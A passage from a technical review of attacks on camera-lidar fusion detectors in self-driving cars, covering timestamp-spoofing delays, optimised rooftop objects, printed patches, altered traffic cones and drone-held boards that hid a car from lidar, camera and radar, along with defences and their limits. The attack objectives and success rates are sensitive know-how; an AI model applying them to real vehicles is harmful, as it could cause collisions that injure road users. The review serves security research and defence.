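The calibration test added random noise to the calibration matrix. The noise in the rotation part was about the size that an error of 1 to 6 degrees would produce. This at least halved the scores on KITTI but hardly changed those on nuScenes. One possible reason is that EPNet and FocalsConv attach image features to individual points, so they are sensitive to errors of a few pixels, while the other three models combine the sensor data at a coarser level.

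The nuScenes figures are still surprisingly good. FUTR3D clearly uses the images, because it lost 12.9 per cent of its score on average when Dong and colleagues added noise to them. It is hard to see why misplacing the image features should then lower its score by less than 1 per cent. The misalignment may have had a weaker effect in the nuScenes test than in the KITTI one, so these results are poor evidence that top-down fusion can tolerate errors of several degrees.

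Newer studies found larger effects at smaller angles. *MambaFusion* (2026) rotated the cameras relative to the lidar in the data and measured the nuScenes detection score, which combines average precision with errors in size, heading and other properties. Without a module that corrects the alignment, the detector lost 3.3 per cent of its score at 0.5 degrees of rotation, which the paper describes as realistic drift for vehicles in service. Heat, vibration and strain on the mountings can cause such drift.

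*MapLightning* (2026) reports how errors in the camera's position and angle affect a top-down method for mapping lanes and road edges. On nuScenes, the largest angle error tested reduced the method's average precision from 26.7 to 12.8, and the largest position error reduced it to 7.5. Mapping is a different task from detecting objects, but the result shows that using a top-down view does not make a method tolerant of bad calibration.

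Dong and colleagues simulated delays by freezing one sensor's data for 2 to 10 frames. The three detectors' scores fell by between 20 and 34 per cent. FUTR3D lost the least and was the most sensitive to image noise, while TransFusion lost the most and was the least sensitive. A detector that relies less on the camera may be less able to correct for old lidar data.

### Deliberate delays

An attacker can cause delays on purpose. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who have access to a vehicle's internal network and change the time stamps on sensor data without altering its content. Fusion software normally uses these stamps to match images with point clouds, so false stamps can make it pair an image and a point cloud from different moments.

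They delayed the data by up to five frames in two detectors. The table gives average precision for cars after a one-frame delay.

| Detector | Dataset | No delay | Camera late | Lidar late | Both late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net | KITTI | 84.1 | almost unchanged | 9.7 | about the same as with lidar late |
| BEVFusion | nuScenes | 88.8 | about 82 | 30.5 | 9.6 |

Shahriar and colleagues conclude that both detectors depend heavily on lidar. BEVFusion did worst when both streams were one frame late, even though the image and the point cloud then matched each other perfectly. It did better with old lidar data and a current image, so the camera data seems to have corrected some of the error. The figures therefore do not show that a mismatch between the sensors caused the collapse.

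The age of the lidar data explains most of this. KITTI's lidar records about ten sweeps a second, so a one-frame delay is 0.1 seconds. The benchmark usually requires an overlap of 0.7 between the predicted and true boxes, and a position error of 0.79 metres along the car's length is enough to fail. A vehicle carrying the lidar at 28 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 0.1 seconds, so at that speed or above, even parked cars would fail the test, however well the detector handled the old scan. On nuScenes, the labels are half a second apart. If each frame of delay in this test is one labelled frame, a car moving at 10 metres per second is 5 metres from where the scan shows it. A lidar-only detector should miss just as many cars.

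Mismatch did matter for tracking, which follows each object from one frame to the next. Shahriar and colleagues tested a tracker that uses both sensors. Delaying its camera data by three frames reduced tracking accuracy by 73 per cent. Delaying both sensors by the same five frames reduced it by only 1.4 per cent, but random delays of up to five frames, which also scrambled the order of the data, reduced it by 60.5 per cent.

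The researchers also carried out the attack on a test bench of four small computers that replayed KITTI recordings over automotive Ethernet. They made the fusion software pair data whose true recording times differed by more than its 0.1-second limit. In a simulation with the Autoware driving system, old lidar data caused the vehicle to miss an oncoming truck and crash into it head-on. In another run, the vehicle braked for a car that had already passed. The simulated vehicle's only camera was for traffic lights, so the crash shows the danger of old lidar data more than a weakness of camera-lidar fusion. Shahriar and colleagues did not test a physical vehicle, and they note that real systems run at higher frame rates than the datasets they used.

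### Remedies and their cost

Varying the training data by cutting, mixing and dropping parts of it, using several standard methods, helped little in Dong and colleagues' tests. One method raised SECOND's average score over all the corruptions by 0.84 points. The same methods lowered PV-RCNN's by more than 4.68 points, because they also made it less accurate on unaltered data. None of them added consistently turned cars to the training set, so the results do not rule out that doing so would help.

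The alignment module in *MambaFusion* learns to match image features with lidar features instead of relying entirely on the calibration. At 0.5 degrees of misalignment, the detector kept 98.1 per cent of its normal score with the module and 96.7 per cent without it. At 2 degrees, the module halved the loss from about 9 points to 4.5, calculated from the published differences. It also raised the score on correctly aligned data by 1.6 points. *FastBEVFusion* similarly lets each lidar feature draw on image features across a range of depths, so that a small calibration error does not cut it off from the right ones. *MapLightning*'s own mapping method does not use the camera's position and angle. Its nuScenes score stayed at 35.3 at every level of error, which was higher than the top-down method's score with perfect calibration.

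Another approach is to recalculate the calibration from the sensor data. *BEVCALIB* (2025) compares features from the two sensors in a top-down view and reports errors one-tenth as large as those of the best earlier method its researchers could reproduce. *CalibBEV* (2026) reports an average improvement of 0.63 degrees on KITTI over the previous best method. *Native-Domain Cross-Attention for Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Calibration Under Large Initial Perturbations* (2026) addresses initial errors of up to 10 degrees and 50 centimetres, which put many lidar points outside the image. Its method recovered the calibration in 88 per cent of cases by a looser standard and 41 per cent by a stricter one.

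These methods are meant to repair badly wrong calibrations. *CalibBEV*'s standard test starts with the sensors up to 10 metres out of position and turned by any angle. Sensors on a vehicle in service are more likely to have drifted by half a degree, and a correction with an error of half a degree would not help them. The published scores measure calibration rather than object detection, so the benefit to a fusion detector is still unmeasured.

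To detect deliberate delays, Shahriar and colleagues built a separate monitor that learns how similar the camera and lidar features normally are over three consecutive frames and raises an alarm when the pattern changes. The probability that it rated a manipulated sample as more suspicious than a normal one was 97 per cent on KITTI and 99 per cent on nuScenes for constant delays, and 92 and 88 per cent for random delays.

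The monitor leaves the detector's normal accuracy unchanged, but false alarms are still a problem if the vehicle slows down in response. At ten pairs of frames a second, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would mean a false alarm every ten seconds on average. A monitor that checks for disagreement between the sensors should also have trouble detecting a delay when both are late by the same amount, the most damaging case for BEVFusion.

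## Driving datasets: objects optimised to hide a vehicle

Some researchers leave the recorded vehicle unchanged and add something to the scene, such as an object on its roof or a printed pattern on its rear. An optimisation program picks the shape or colours that make the detector most likely to miss the vehicle. The vehicle's heading and distance vary only because the dataset contains vehicles in many positions.

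These studies therefore answer a different question from Huang and colleagues' search. The adversary searches for the worst object, o, and the recorded scenes supply the headings:

min over o of the average over scenes i of s(x_i + o, p_i + o)

Here x_i + o and p_i + o are the image and point cloud of scene i after a renderer has added the object to both, and s is the detector's score for the vehicle. The image and point cloud are consistent with each other, as they are when a car turns. But the success rate is an average over headings and distances, so a rate of 40 per cent could mean that the object hides two in five vehicles at every heading, or that it hides every vehicle at some headings and none at others.

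### One rooftop object for each dataset

In their 2021 rooftop study, Tu and colleagues attacked MMF, a detector from 2019, so their numbers do not measure current systems. MMF processes the image and the point cloud in separate networks, projects the image features into 3D, and outputs boxes as seen from above. The researchers optimised two objects that do not depend on any particular scene, one for all 12,284 vehicles in KITTI and the other for all 77,818 in XENITH, a dataset that self-driving cars recorded in North American cities.

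The attack has to suppress every candidate box for a vehicle, not just the best one. For every candidate b that overlaps the true box b*, Tu and colleagues add up the penalty

−IoU(b, b*) × log(1 − score(b))

and change the object to make the total smaller. A well-placed candidate with a score of 0.9 adds about 2.3, while one with a score of 0.1 adds only 0.1, so the optimisation works hardest on confident boxes in the right place. A second term rewards false detections elsewhere. The calculation follows the effect of each change through the detector, which makes this a white-box attack.

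A vehicle counts as hidden if the detector found it with an IoU above 0.7 before the attack and no longer does. An attack succeeds overall if it hides the vehicle or creates at least one false detection. The table gives both rates in per cent. The attack on the lidar-only detector is an earlier one from *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020), which also put an object on the roof but optimised it for lidar alone.

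| Detector | Object optimised against | KITTI, hidden | KITTI, overall | XENITH, hidden | XENITH, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar-only | lidar | 31.85 | 33.23 | 23.80 | 32.60 |
| MMF | nothing (random object) | 5.68 | 7.64 | 5.06 | 9.17 |
| MMF | lidar | 7.99 | 10.11 | 9.52 | 15.33 |
| MMF | image | 26.06 | 28.43 | 42.81 | 49.59 |
| MMF | both | 32.76 | 34.68 | 43.15 | 49.76 |

Random objects hid only about one vehicle in twenty, so unfamiliar roof cargo alone does not explain the results. Objects optimised against the lidar input did little better. On XENITH, optimising against the image alone worked almost as well as optimising against both inputs.

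Adding a camera therefore protected the detector from lidar attacks but exposed it to image attacks. On XENITH, the overall attack success rate rose from about 33 per cent for the lidar-only detector to 50 per cent for MMF. On KITTI the two rates differ by less than 1.5 points, so the claim that fusion made detection more vulnerable rests mainly on one dataset. The experiments also don't fully separate the two sensors, because Tu and colleagues rendered the object into both inputs even when they optimised it for only one. A shape chosen for its effect on the image therefore also moved lidar points.

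MMF was not publicly available, but *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tested the same idea on two open-source detectors. One was EPNet, the fusion detector that lost 14 points in Gao and colleagues' tests with inserted cars. In the other, Frustum-PointNet, an image network first draws 2D boxes. A 3D network then processes only the lidar points behind each box, so it does not search for cars that the image network missed.

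Placing the object on every car in KITTI's validation set cut average precision for the easiest cars from nearly 96 to 22 for EPNet and from 91 to 29 for Frustum-PointNet. The object hid more than half of the cars from each model. The image again contributed more to the attack than the point cloud. EPNet resisted lidar-only attacks much better than Frustum-PointNet, which Abdelfattah and colleagues think is because EPNet mixes image features directly into the lidar data.

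### False detections far behind the object

The rooftop object could also make MMF report vehicles far from the object, because a pixel has a direction but no depth. When the detector projects image features into 3D, it attaches each feature to the lidar points along the same line of sight, however far away they are.

Suppose the object is 15 metres away and a laser pulse passes 10 centimetres to the side of it before hitting a wall at 60 metres. With a focal length of 700 pixels, the point on the wall falls less than 5 pixels from the object in the image. Each image feature summarises a neighbourhood of pixels, so the detector can give that point features that carry the object's colours, even though the wall is 45 metres behind the object. Tu and colleagues plotted the features and found that strong image features dominated the result after fusion and produced the distant boxes.

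Timing errors between camera and lidar can cause the same mismatch, since they also shift points by a few pixels. Such mismatches presumably occur around the edges of ordinary cars too. The optimisation adds a pattern whose features look enough like a vehicle once they are attached to the wrong points.

False detections were much rarer than hidden vehicles. On XENITH they occurred in 11.77 per cent of attacks, compared with 4.15 per cent for random objects. Tu and colleagues consider missing a vehicle the more dangerous error, because the autonomous car may drive into it.

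### Transfer and defences

An object optimised on one dataset worked much less well on the other. On XENITH, the KITTI object succeeded in 16.88 per cent of cases, compared with 49.76 per cent for the object made for XENITH. On KITTI, the XENITH object succeeded in 18.22 per cent of cases, still about twice the rate for random objects, compared with 34.68 per cent for the KITTI object. Tu and colleagues suspect that differences in image resolution and sensor hardware weakened the transfer. Both tests used the same detector design, so they provide little evidence about how well an attacker who doesn't know the design would do.

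The researchers then tried to defend the XENITH detector by compressing the images as JPEGs, which removes fine detail. This left the attack's overall success rate at 49.60 per cent. They suggest the object doesn't rely on fine detail, because it was optimised using views from so many angles and distances.

Adversarial training worked far better. It trains the detector on scenes that contain the object while the attack keeps updating the object, and it cut the attack's success rate to 14.97 per cent. Adding feature denoising, in which the image network averages each feature with similar ones elsewhere in the picture, cut the rate further to 10.82 per cent. Average precision on normal data fell only from 84.64 to 83.97.

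Nearly all of that improvement came from a drop in the share of hidden vehicles, from 43.15 to 3.57 per cent. False detections fell only from 11.77 to 7.53 per cent, still above the rate that random objects caused in the undefended detector. Tu and colleagues argue this is because training can make the image features more reliable but cannot correct the match between a pixel and a lidar point far behind it. They propose fusion modules that account for 3D geometry and for when each lidar point was recorded.

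They also warn that adversarial training is specific to the attack used in training. Unlike a certified defence, it provides no guarantees, and there is no particular reason to expect a detector trained against rooftop objects to handle a car turned by 25 degrees any better.

### Patterns that only the camera can see

Cao and colleagues expected flat printed patterns to work poorly against fusion systems that give the lidar data enough weight. Others were finding exceptions at about the same time. In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) changed only the image and made a fusion detector miss real objects and report ones that weren't there.

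Cheng and colleagues tested six newer fusion detectors and the camera-only BEVFormer on nuScenes recordings. In one test they put an optimised patch on the rear of a vehicle ahead, and the table gives that vehicle's average score. In another they put the patch on the road and measured the effect on all nearby objects, and the table gives the average precision over seven object classes.

| Detector | Sensors | Score, no patch | Score, patch on vehicle | Precision, no patch | Precision, patch on road |
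|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | both | 0.66 | 0.07 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| DeepInteraction | both | 0.66 | 0.11 | 80.7 | 80.8 |
| UVTR | both | 0.89 | 0.19 | 85.0 | 86.2 |
| PointAugmenting | both | 0.73 | 0.18 | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | both | 0.71 | 0.22 | 88.6 | 55.3 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | both | 0.71 | 0.17 | 82.4 | 35.3 |
| BEVFormer | camera | 0.96 | 0.10 | 51.9 | 51.4 |

The patch on the vehicle lowered every average score below 0.3, the cut-off that Cheng and colleagues used. The patch on the road affected only the two BEVFusion models. These results are much narrower than the rooftop ones because each test optimised the patch on the first half of a single recorded clip and evaluated it on the second half. The scores in the first test therefore come from one vehicle on one stretch of road.

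It may seem odd that a detector with good lidar data would lose the car. Cheng and colleagues explain it with a simplified fusion layer, in which each fused feature c is a weighted sum of image and lidar features. If the patch changes an image feature by Δ and that feature has weight w, then

c' = c + wΔ

and the error carries on through the rest of the network. The lidar features are still correct, but nothing in the sum tells the network to ignore the image.

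The weight also does not need to be large. On nuScenes, DeepInteraction's published average precision was 69.2 with lidar alone and 69.9 with both sensors. The camera added less than a point on ordinary data, yet a patch visible only to the camera cut the target's score by 83 per cent. Training sets the weights on ordinary images, in which Δ is never as extreme as an optimiser can make it. A sensor's contribution to average accuracy is therefore not a reliable measure of how much harm it can do.

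Cheng and colleagues varied the patch's distance and angle, which is closer to shifting and rotating an object. In simulation, the largest of three patches kept DeepInteraction's score for the vehicle below 0.15 at every distance tested from 5 to 15 metres. The smallest patch did so only up to 6 metres, and at 15 metres the score was 0.63, almost the same as without a patch. A road patch turned by up to 15 degrees either way still reduced BEVFusion-PKU's average precision by 48 to 70 per cent.

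Moving the road patch had a more abrupt effect. The patch reduced the detector's precision by 59 per cent at 9 metres, by 9 per cent at 9.5 metres and by almost nothing at 10 metres. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a more distant patch covers too few pixels. By simple geometry, though, moving it back half a metre shrinks its area in the image by only about 15 per cent, so the attack seems to fail at a threshold rather than fade gradually. FocalsConv's confidence also fell suddenly between 12 and 13 metres, but that shift hurt the detector, while moving the road patch away helped it.

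An object beside a vehicle can work like the patch on the road. In an attack on cameras only, *SABER* (2025) placed an optimised object near other vehicles, kept its appearance consistent across camera views, and caused top-down detectors to miss those vehicles or report extra ones.

### Whether newer fusion designs resist

Fusion still reduces the damage from a bad image. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, added optimised pixel noise to nuScenes images. At the strongest setting of a one-step attack, the nuScenes detection score fell by 10.0 points for the camera-lidar detector BEVFusion and by 30.6 for the camera-only BEVFormer. But BEVFusion was less robust when they perturbed the point cloud as well, as we would expect from the common-cause argument.

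Cheng and colleagues traced the detectors' differing vulnerability to the road patch to the network that processes the image. Both BEVFusion models used a transformer, which relates each part of the image to distant parts, so a pattern on the road can affect the detection of a pedestrian several metres away. The detectors that resisted the patch mostly used a convolutional network, which builds features from small groups of neighbouring pixels. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a convolutional network, the sensitive areas shrank towards the objects. They recommend this design, but they only mapped the sensitive areas and did not repeat the attack. The design also does not protect against a patch on the vehicle itself, which worked on both kinds of network.

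Late fusion keeps the lidar detector's result intact, so a program could compare it with the camera's and raise an alarm if they differ. Cheng and colleagues point out that the system would still have to decide which result is correct. Khan and colleagues name defences that check for consistency between sensors as one of the gaps in the field. Such a check might catch a printed patch, since the lidar network still detects a car, but it would not catch an object that misleads both networks.

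Recent work on robust fusion has often addressed faults instead of attacks. In *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) add a small module after the fusion step of an existing detector to suppress damaged regions and restore weak signals. They report gains of 1.2 per cent with missing cameras and 4.4 per cent in low light. Those faults were not optimised to fool the detector, so the gains don't show whether the module would defend against an adversarial patch.

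### An object that persists over time

Many current detectors use data from several moments. BEVFusion and DeepInteraction combine the latest lidar sweep with nine or ten earlier ones, and BEVFormer keeps a memory of earlier images. An attack that alters only the latest data leaves the earlier evidence of the target vehicle intact. *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore fixes an object at one point in the world and renders it into the current and earlier data from the autonomous vehicle's position at each moment.

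Cui and colleagues optimised a traffic cone to hide the cone itself, not a vehicle, so their results are recent evidence about fusion detectors but only indirect evidence about hiding cars. The attack is white-box and entirely digital, with a separate cone for each detector. They placed the cone 6.5 metres ahead in nuScenes scenes that they had not used for the optimisation. An attack succeeded if the detector's score for the cone fell below 0.3. The table gives the average score, with the success rate in brackets.

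| Detector | Sensors | Unaltered cone | Colours optimised | Shape optimised | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInteraction | both | 0.54 | 0.03 (100%) | 0.34 (34%) | 0.02 (100%) |
| BEVFusion | both | 0.44 | 0.37 (23%) | 0.24 (60%) | 0.18 (81%) |
| BEVFormer | camera | 0.79 | 0.10 (85%) | – | – |

Random colours that changed the image by a similar amount did not lower the scores, so the optimisation caused the drop. However, Cui and colleagues tested only placements favourable to the detectors, keeping the 181 of 450 in which all three recognised the unaltered cone. In the other 60 per cent, at least one detector missed an ordinary rendered cone 6.5 metres away. The rendering may have caused some of these misses, and if so, it would also affect how well the attack carries over to a real cone.

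To compare the sensors, the researchers gave each fusion detector the altered cone in one input and the unaltered cone in the other. The altered image alone hid the cone from DeepInteraction in all 181 placements, and the altered lidar data alone did so in 51. Against BEVFusion, the altered lidar data succeeded 116 times out of 180 and the altered image only 44. Tu and colleagues' finding that the image is the weak point therefore doesn't hold for every fusion detector. The comparison somewhat favours the lidar attack, because the researchers changed the cone in every lidar sweep but only in the current front image.

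The older sweeps affected the score even for an unaltered cone. It scored 0.33 when Cui and colleagues put it only in BEVFusion's latest sweep, and 0.44 when they rendered it into every sweep. Optimising the cone lowered its score by 0.14 in the latest-sweep test and by 0.26 in the every-sweep test. A test that inserts an object into a single sweep can therefore understate both how well a detector finds ordinary objects and how effective an attack is.

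BEVFormer's memory gave it some protection from a brief disturbance. Its average score was 0.24 when the cone was altered only in the current image, and 0.10 when it was altered in the earlier images too. By analogy, a detector with a memory might detect a car more reliably when the car passes through a bad heading than when it is parked at one, but nobody has tested this.

Cui and colleagues also trained versions of the cone at three headings and tested them in other positions. DeepInteraction's average score stayed at about 0.05 or lower at every distance from 5 to 10 metres and every heading up to 45 degrees either way. BEVFusion's score stayed between 0.28 and 0.31 as the heading changed, but fell from 0.35 at 5 metres to 0.17 at 10. BEVFormer recovered as the cone moved away from the trained positions. Its score rose from 0.07 at 6.5 metres to 0.60 at 10 metres, and was above 0.5 at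 45 degrees.

These results come closest to testing rotation and shifting in this group of studies, but they transfer poorly to a car. A cone has much the same outline from every side, so turning it mainly changes which part of the coloured pattern faces the camera, whereas turning a car also changes its outline. Cui and colleagues also do not give the unaltered cone's score at each position, so BEVFusion's low score at 10 metres could mean that the attack works better there, or that the detector is worse at detecting any cone at that distance.

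## Physical tests: printed objects and real sensors

A rendered cone has exactly the shape and colours that the optimisation gave it, but sensor readings of a real cone also depend on the printer, the light and sensor errors. Cao and colleagues checked how much of MSF-ADV, their white-box attack that deforms everyday objects, would carry over to physical objects. They describe their 2021 work as the first security study of camera-lidar fusion for driving.

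They ran four main tests, each with a different mixture of real and simulated parts.

| Test | Real | Simulated or missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI scenes | recorded streets | the object, in both inputs | hidden in 91–100% of scenes |
| Full-size cube | printed cube, road, lidar on a vehicle | no camera | missed in 107 of 108 frames |
| Miniature road | small printed cone, lidar, camera | full-size scene | hidden at 17 or 18 of 20 positions |
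| Driving simulator | Apollo's driving software | vehicle, road, cone, sensor data | collision in 100 of 100 runs |

No full-size vehicle crashed in any of these physical tests. Cao and colleagues did not try the whole attack on a real autonomous vehicle because of cost and safety concerns.

### Recorded scenes

The first test used a one-metre-high traffic cone, a bench, and a toy car large enough for a child to sit in. Cao and colleagues rendered each 7 metres ahead in 100 KITTI scenes, using only scenes where the detectors found the unaltered object. They chose 7 metres because it is roughly the braking distance at 40 kilometres an hour.

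Pairing each of two lidar networks with each of two camera networks gave four fusion systems. An attack succeeded only if both networks in a system missed the object. Both networks missed the cone and the bench in every scene, and the toy car in 91 to 97 per cent of scenes, depending on the system.

No point on the cone's surface moved more than 2 centimetres along any axis, and with a limit of 1 centimetre the cone still went undetected in 93 per cent of scenes. Random dents of about the same average size hid it in only 8 per cent. Dents from ordinary use are therefore unlikely to hide a cone, whereas a car can reach a heading that causes errors just by changing lanes.

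Cao and colleagues appear to have optimised a new object for each scene, since they count the shapes tried per scene when they compare methods. If so, the 100 per cent figure means that the optimisation nearly always finds a shape that works in a given place, and it doesn't show whether one cone would work in 100 places. Tu and colleagues tried the harder task of making one rooftop object work in many scenes, and their success rates were much lower.

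### The cube and the miniature road

Early in the project, Cao and colleagues had access to a vehicle with a high-end lidar. They printed a 75-centimetre cube to represent a rock, put it on a quiet road and drove around it. The lidar network from Apollo 2.5, then the newest version, detected a plain cube of the same size in 84 of 99 frames, but detected the printed one in 1 of 108.

The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the sample is narrow. The 108 frames, recorded at ten sweeps a second, cover only about 11 seconds and all show the same object. The researchers then lost access to the vehicle, so they never repeated the test with a camera.

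To test both sensors together, the researchers built a miniature road in the laboratory. They printed a cone at about a seventh of full size, recorded it with a small lidar and a phone camera, and scaled up the point cloud. At 20 random positions, the newer Apollo system detected an ordinary miniature cone 19 times. Both of its networks missed the altered cone at 18 of the same positions, a miss rate of 90 per cent. If the positions are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate is about 70 to 97 per cent.

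A cone that is 6.67 times smaller and 6.67 times closer fills the same angle, so about as many laser pulses hit it. But the lidar's measurement errors don't shrink with the cone. An error of 1 centimetre in the laboratory equals 6.7 centimetres at full size, more than three times the 2-centimetre limit on the changes in shape. The ordinary cone was still detected despite the same errors, so the errors alone don't explain the result, but a full-size test could come out differently.

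The positions matter more, because all 20 lay in a patch 6 centimetres square where the detectors had found the ordinary cone most reliably. At full size, the cone would have been 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors. Cao and colleagues estimate that a vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres an hour has to start braking at twice that distance. They had also optimised the cone using images and point clouds from the same miniature road. The test shows that a printed object can fool both kinds of sensor at once, but it provides little evidence about whether this would work at distances where a detection could still prevent a crash.

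### The collision in the simulator

To find out whether a missed cone leads to a crash, Cao and colleagues connected Apollo to LGSVL, a driving simulator that supplies camera and lidar data. Apollo drove along a single lane at 30 kilometres an hour towards a cone in the middle. It stopped for an ordinary cone in all 100 runs and hit the altered cone in all 100. According to the logs, both networks missed the altered cone in every frame.

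The 100 runs differed slightly because of randomness in the simulator and delays between software modules, but they all repeated one encounter with the same cone on the same road, so they cannot be used to estimate a crash rate for other roads. The runs show that nothing later in Apollo's software made up for the missing detection, which the KITTI test could not show.

### Approach angles and positions

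Huang and colleagues' adversary needs only one bad heading or distance, but an attacker who leaves an object on the road has the opposite problem. The approaching vehicle determines the distance and angle, and the object has to work at nearly all of them. If s(o, z) is the detector's score for object o seen at distance and angle z, the object stays hidden for a whole approach only if

max over z of s(o, z) < the cut-off

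Cao and colleagues optimised the average over z, which is easier to calculate than the maximum. During optimisation, they placed the object at random distances of 5 to 35 metres, shifted it up to 0.3 metres to either side, and turned it up to 5 degrees either way. They then tested the cone at 20 random positions in each of three distance ranges, and it stayed hidden from both networks in 95.5 to 96.6 per cent of cases. Even cones optimised for a single position stayed hidden across these positions in about 80 per cent of cases.

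The test hardly varied the viewing angle, although the paper describes the result as robustness to approach positions and angles. The sideways offsets were at most 0.1 metres, which changes the direction of view by about 1.1 degrees at 5 metres and 0.2 degrees at 35 metres. A vehicle coming round a bend would see the cone from other sides.

The 96 per cent success rate is also per position, not per approach. If detections were independent, the cone would stay hidden through 20 consecutive frames only 44 per cent of the time. In practice, detections at neighbouring positions are probably correlated, and a single detection may not be enough to make the vehicle brake.

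### Transfer and defences

A version of the toy car made for one of the four fusion systems also hid from the others in about 75 per cent of cases on average. This is weaker evidence for black-box attacks than it seems, because the four systems share parts. They combine two lidar networks and two camera networks, so 8 of the 12 possible transfers change only one network, and the attacker already knows the other. In the miniature test, replacing the lidar network with the older one left the cone hidden at 17 of the 20 positions, but the camera network stayed the same. Cao and colleagues left learned fusion, as in MVX-Net or FocalsConv, to later work.

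Cao and colleagues tried several defences that filter the input. The best was median smoothing, which replaces each pixel or lidar point with the median of its surroundings. It cut the attack's success rate to 66 per cent without affecting detection of the ordinary cone, but they note that attackers in other settings have got round such filters by taking them into account. Retraining the YOLOv3 camera network on examples of altered benches reduced the rate for benches to 69 per cent. Adversarial training reduced the success rate only to 95 per cent, a much smaller reduction than Tu and colleagues achieved against rooftop objects. Cao and colleagues used only two optimisation steps in each round of training, because every step required rendering the object and running both networks, and they suspect this was too few.

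They also suggest, but did not test, adding cameras or lidars at different places on the vehicle. This could also help with a turned car, because each sensor would see it at a different angle. For a car 10 metres ahead, mounting a sensor 1.5 metres to the side changes the apparent heading by about 8.5 degrees. That might be enough to avoid a failure that occurs only within a range of a few degrees, but not one that spans 20 degrees.

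### A real car and three sensors

In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested in conditions much closer to real traffic. They fitted a full-size car with a lidar, a camera and a radar and drove it towards a parked saloon, from 30 metres away to 5. Two boards with a combined area of about a quarter of a square metre hid the saloon from the car's sensor fusion system. In the main experiment, drones held the boards near the saloon. In another, the researchers disguised the boards as advertising and mounted them on the saloon.

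The boards' coloured pattern misleads the camera network, their position adds or blocks lidar points, and their metal surface reflects radar waves away from the receiver. The attack is white-box, and the attacker chooses the stretch of road. The camera system used YOLOv3, the lidar system used PointPillars, and the radar system used conventional signal processing. The table gives the percentage of frames in which each sensor's detector found the saloon.

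| Condition | Frames | Lidar | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drone test | 343 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Boards held by drones | 351 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Before the advertising test | 161 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Boards disguised as advertising | 138 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Zhu and colleagues counted the saloon as detected if any one sensor found it, the rule most favourable to the defender. Before the attack, at least one sensor found it in every frame. With the attack, the system missed it in 90 per cent of frames in the drone test. The attack is a physical example of a common cause, since the same two boards made three sensors fail together, which they almost never did otherwise.

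Small rotations and shifts of the boards made little difference. With position errors of 15 centimetres or heading errors of 12 degrees, the system still detected the saloon in only about a tenth of frames. The detection rate was 9 per cent when approaching from directly behind or from the right, and 12 per cent when approaching from behind and to the left. These tolerances, measured with real sensors, are wider than those in Cao and colleagues' position test.

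Large shifts in the boards' position mattered much more than rotation. Using 100 KITTI scenes, Zhu and colleagues measured how much the confidence for the target car could change as they moved or turned the boards. Moving them changed it by 0.81 for lidar and 0.94 for the camera, while turning them changed it by only 0.15 and 0.12. When they placed the boards randomly and optimised everything else, the attack succeeded in 1 per cent of scenes, compared with 94 per cent for the full method. These results apply to small flat boards beside a car and do not show that moving a car matters more than turning one.

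The study tested learned camera-lidar fusion only on the same KITTI scenes, by adding the boards to the recorded data. This reduced BEVFusion's detection rate from 100 to 8 per cent. Retraining the detectors to depend less on the most sensitive locations lowered the attack's success rate on the study's main system to 50 per cent.

### Detections that come too late

With the boards in place, no sensor detected the saloon in any frame beyond 15 metres. The system detected it in 5 per cent of frames between 15 and 10 metres, and in 24 per cent between 10 and 5 metres. Zhu and colleagues argue that these detections come too late, and that the vehicle might ignore them anyway. To avoid braking for false detections, the trackers in Apollo and Autoware accept a new object only after several detections within a short time.

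The researchers passed the recorded detections to Apollo's planning software. It planned to stop 8 metres short of the saloon when there were no boards, but with the boards its planned path ran into the saloon in both of the places they tested. As in Cao and colleagues' study, the collision happened only in software.

Zhu and colleagues also found that speed had little effect on the detection rate between 8 and 32 kilometres an hour, because the detector handles each frame separately. But when a tracker is involved, the same detection rate per frame can lead to a collision at one speed and not at another, because a slower vehicle records more frames over the same distance. Suppose that a tracker accepts an object after three detections, and that between 10 metres and 5 the detector has an independent 24 per cent chance of detecting the saloon in each frame. At ten frames a second, a vehicle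 travelling at 32 kilometres an hour records about 6 frames over that distance, and the tracker accepts the saloon 15 per cent of the time. At 8 kilometres an hour, the vehicle records about 22 frames, and the tracker accepts the saloon 93 per cent of the time. The slower vehicle could also stop in less than half a metre under firm braking, so it would probably avoid the crash.

Scoring single frames hides this difference. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues rate how continuous each error is and reserve the top rating for attacks that succeed in at least 90 per cent of frames. They add that a tracker can turn an intermittent error into a continuous one. Khan and colleagues list short evaluations and limited real-world testing among the main gaps in the field.

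Tracking probably helps more with a turning car than with a hidden one. A car that changes lanes was usually visible beforehand, so the tracker is already following it and can estimate its position through a few missed frames. The boards and the altered cone prevent the tracker from ever starting a track for the object.

The systems in these physical tests did not take earlier lidar sweeps as input, unlike the fusion detectors that Cui and colleagues attacked. The detectors were also old. The main targets in the 2024 study were still YOLOv3, from 2018, and PointPillars, from 2019.

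### Whether radar would help

Radar may help against attacks that target only cameras and lidar, as Cao and colleagues' did. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison on KITTI data, an object on the car's roof hid the car from the camera network in 99 per cent of scenes but never from the radar, so the attack always failed under a rule that accepts a detection from any sensor. The boards succeeded because they were designed to fool the radar as well.

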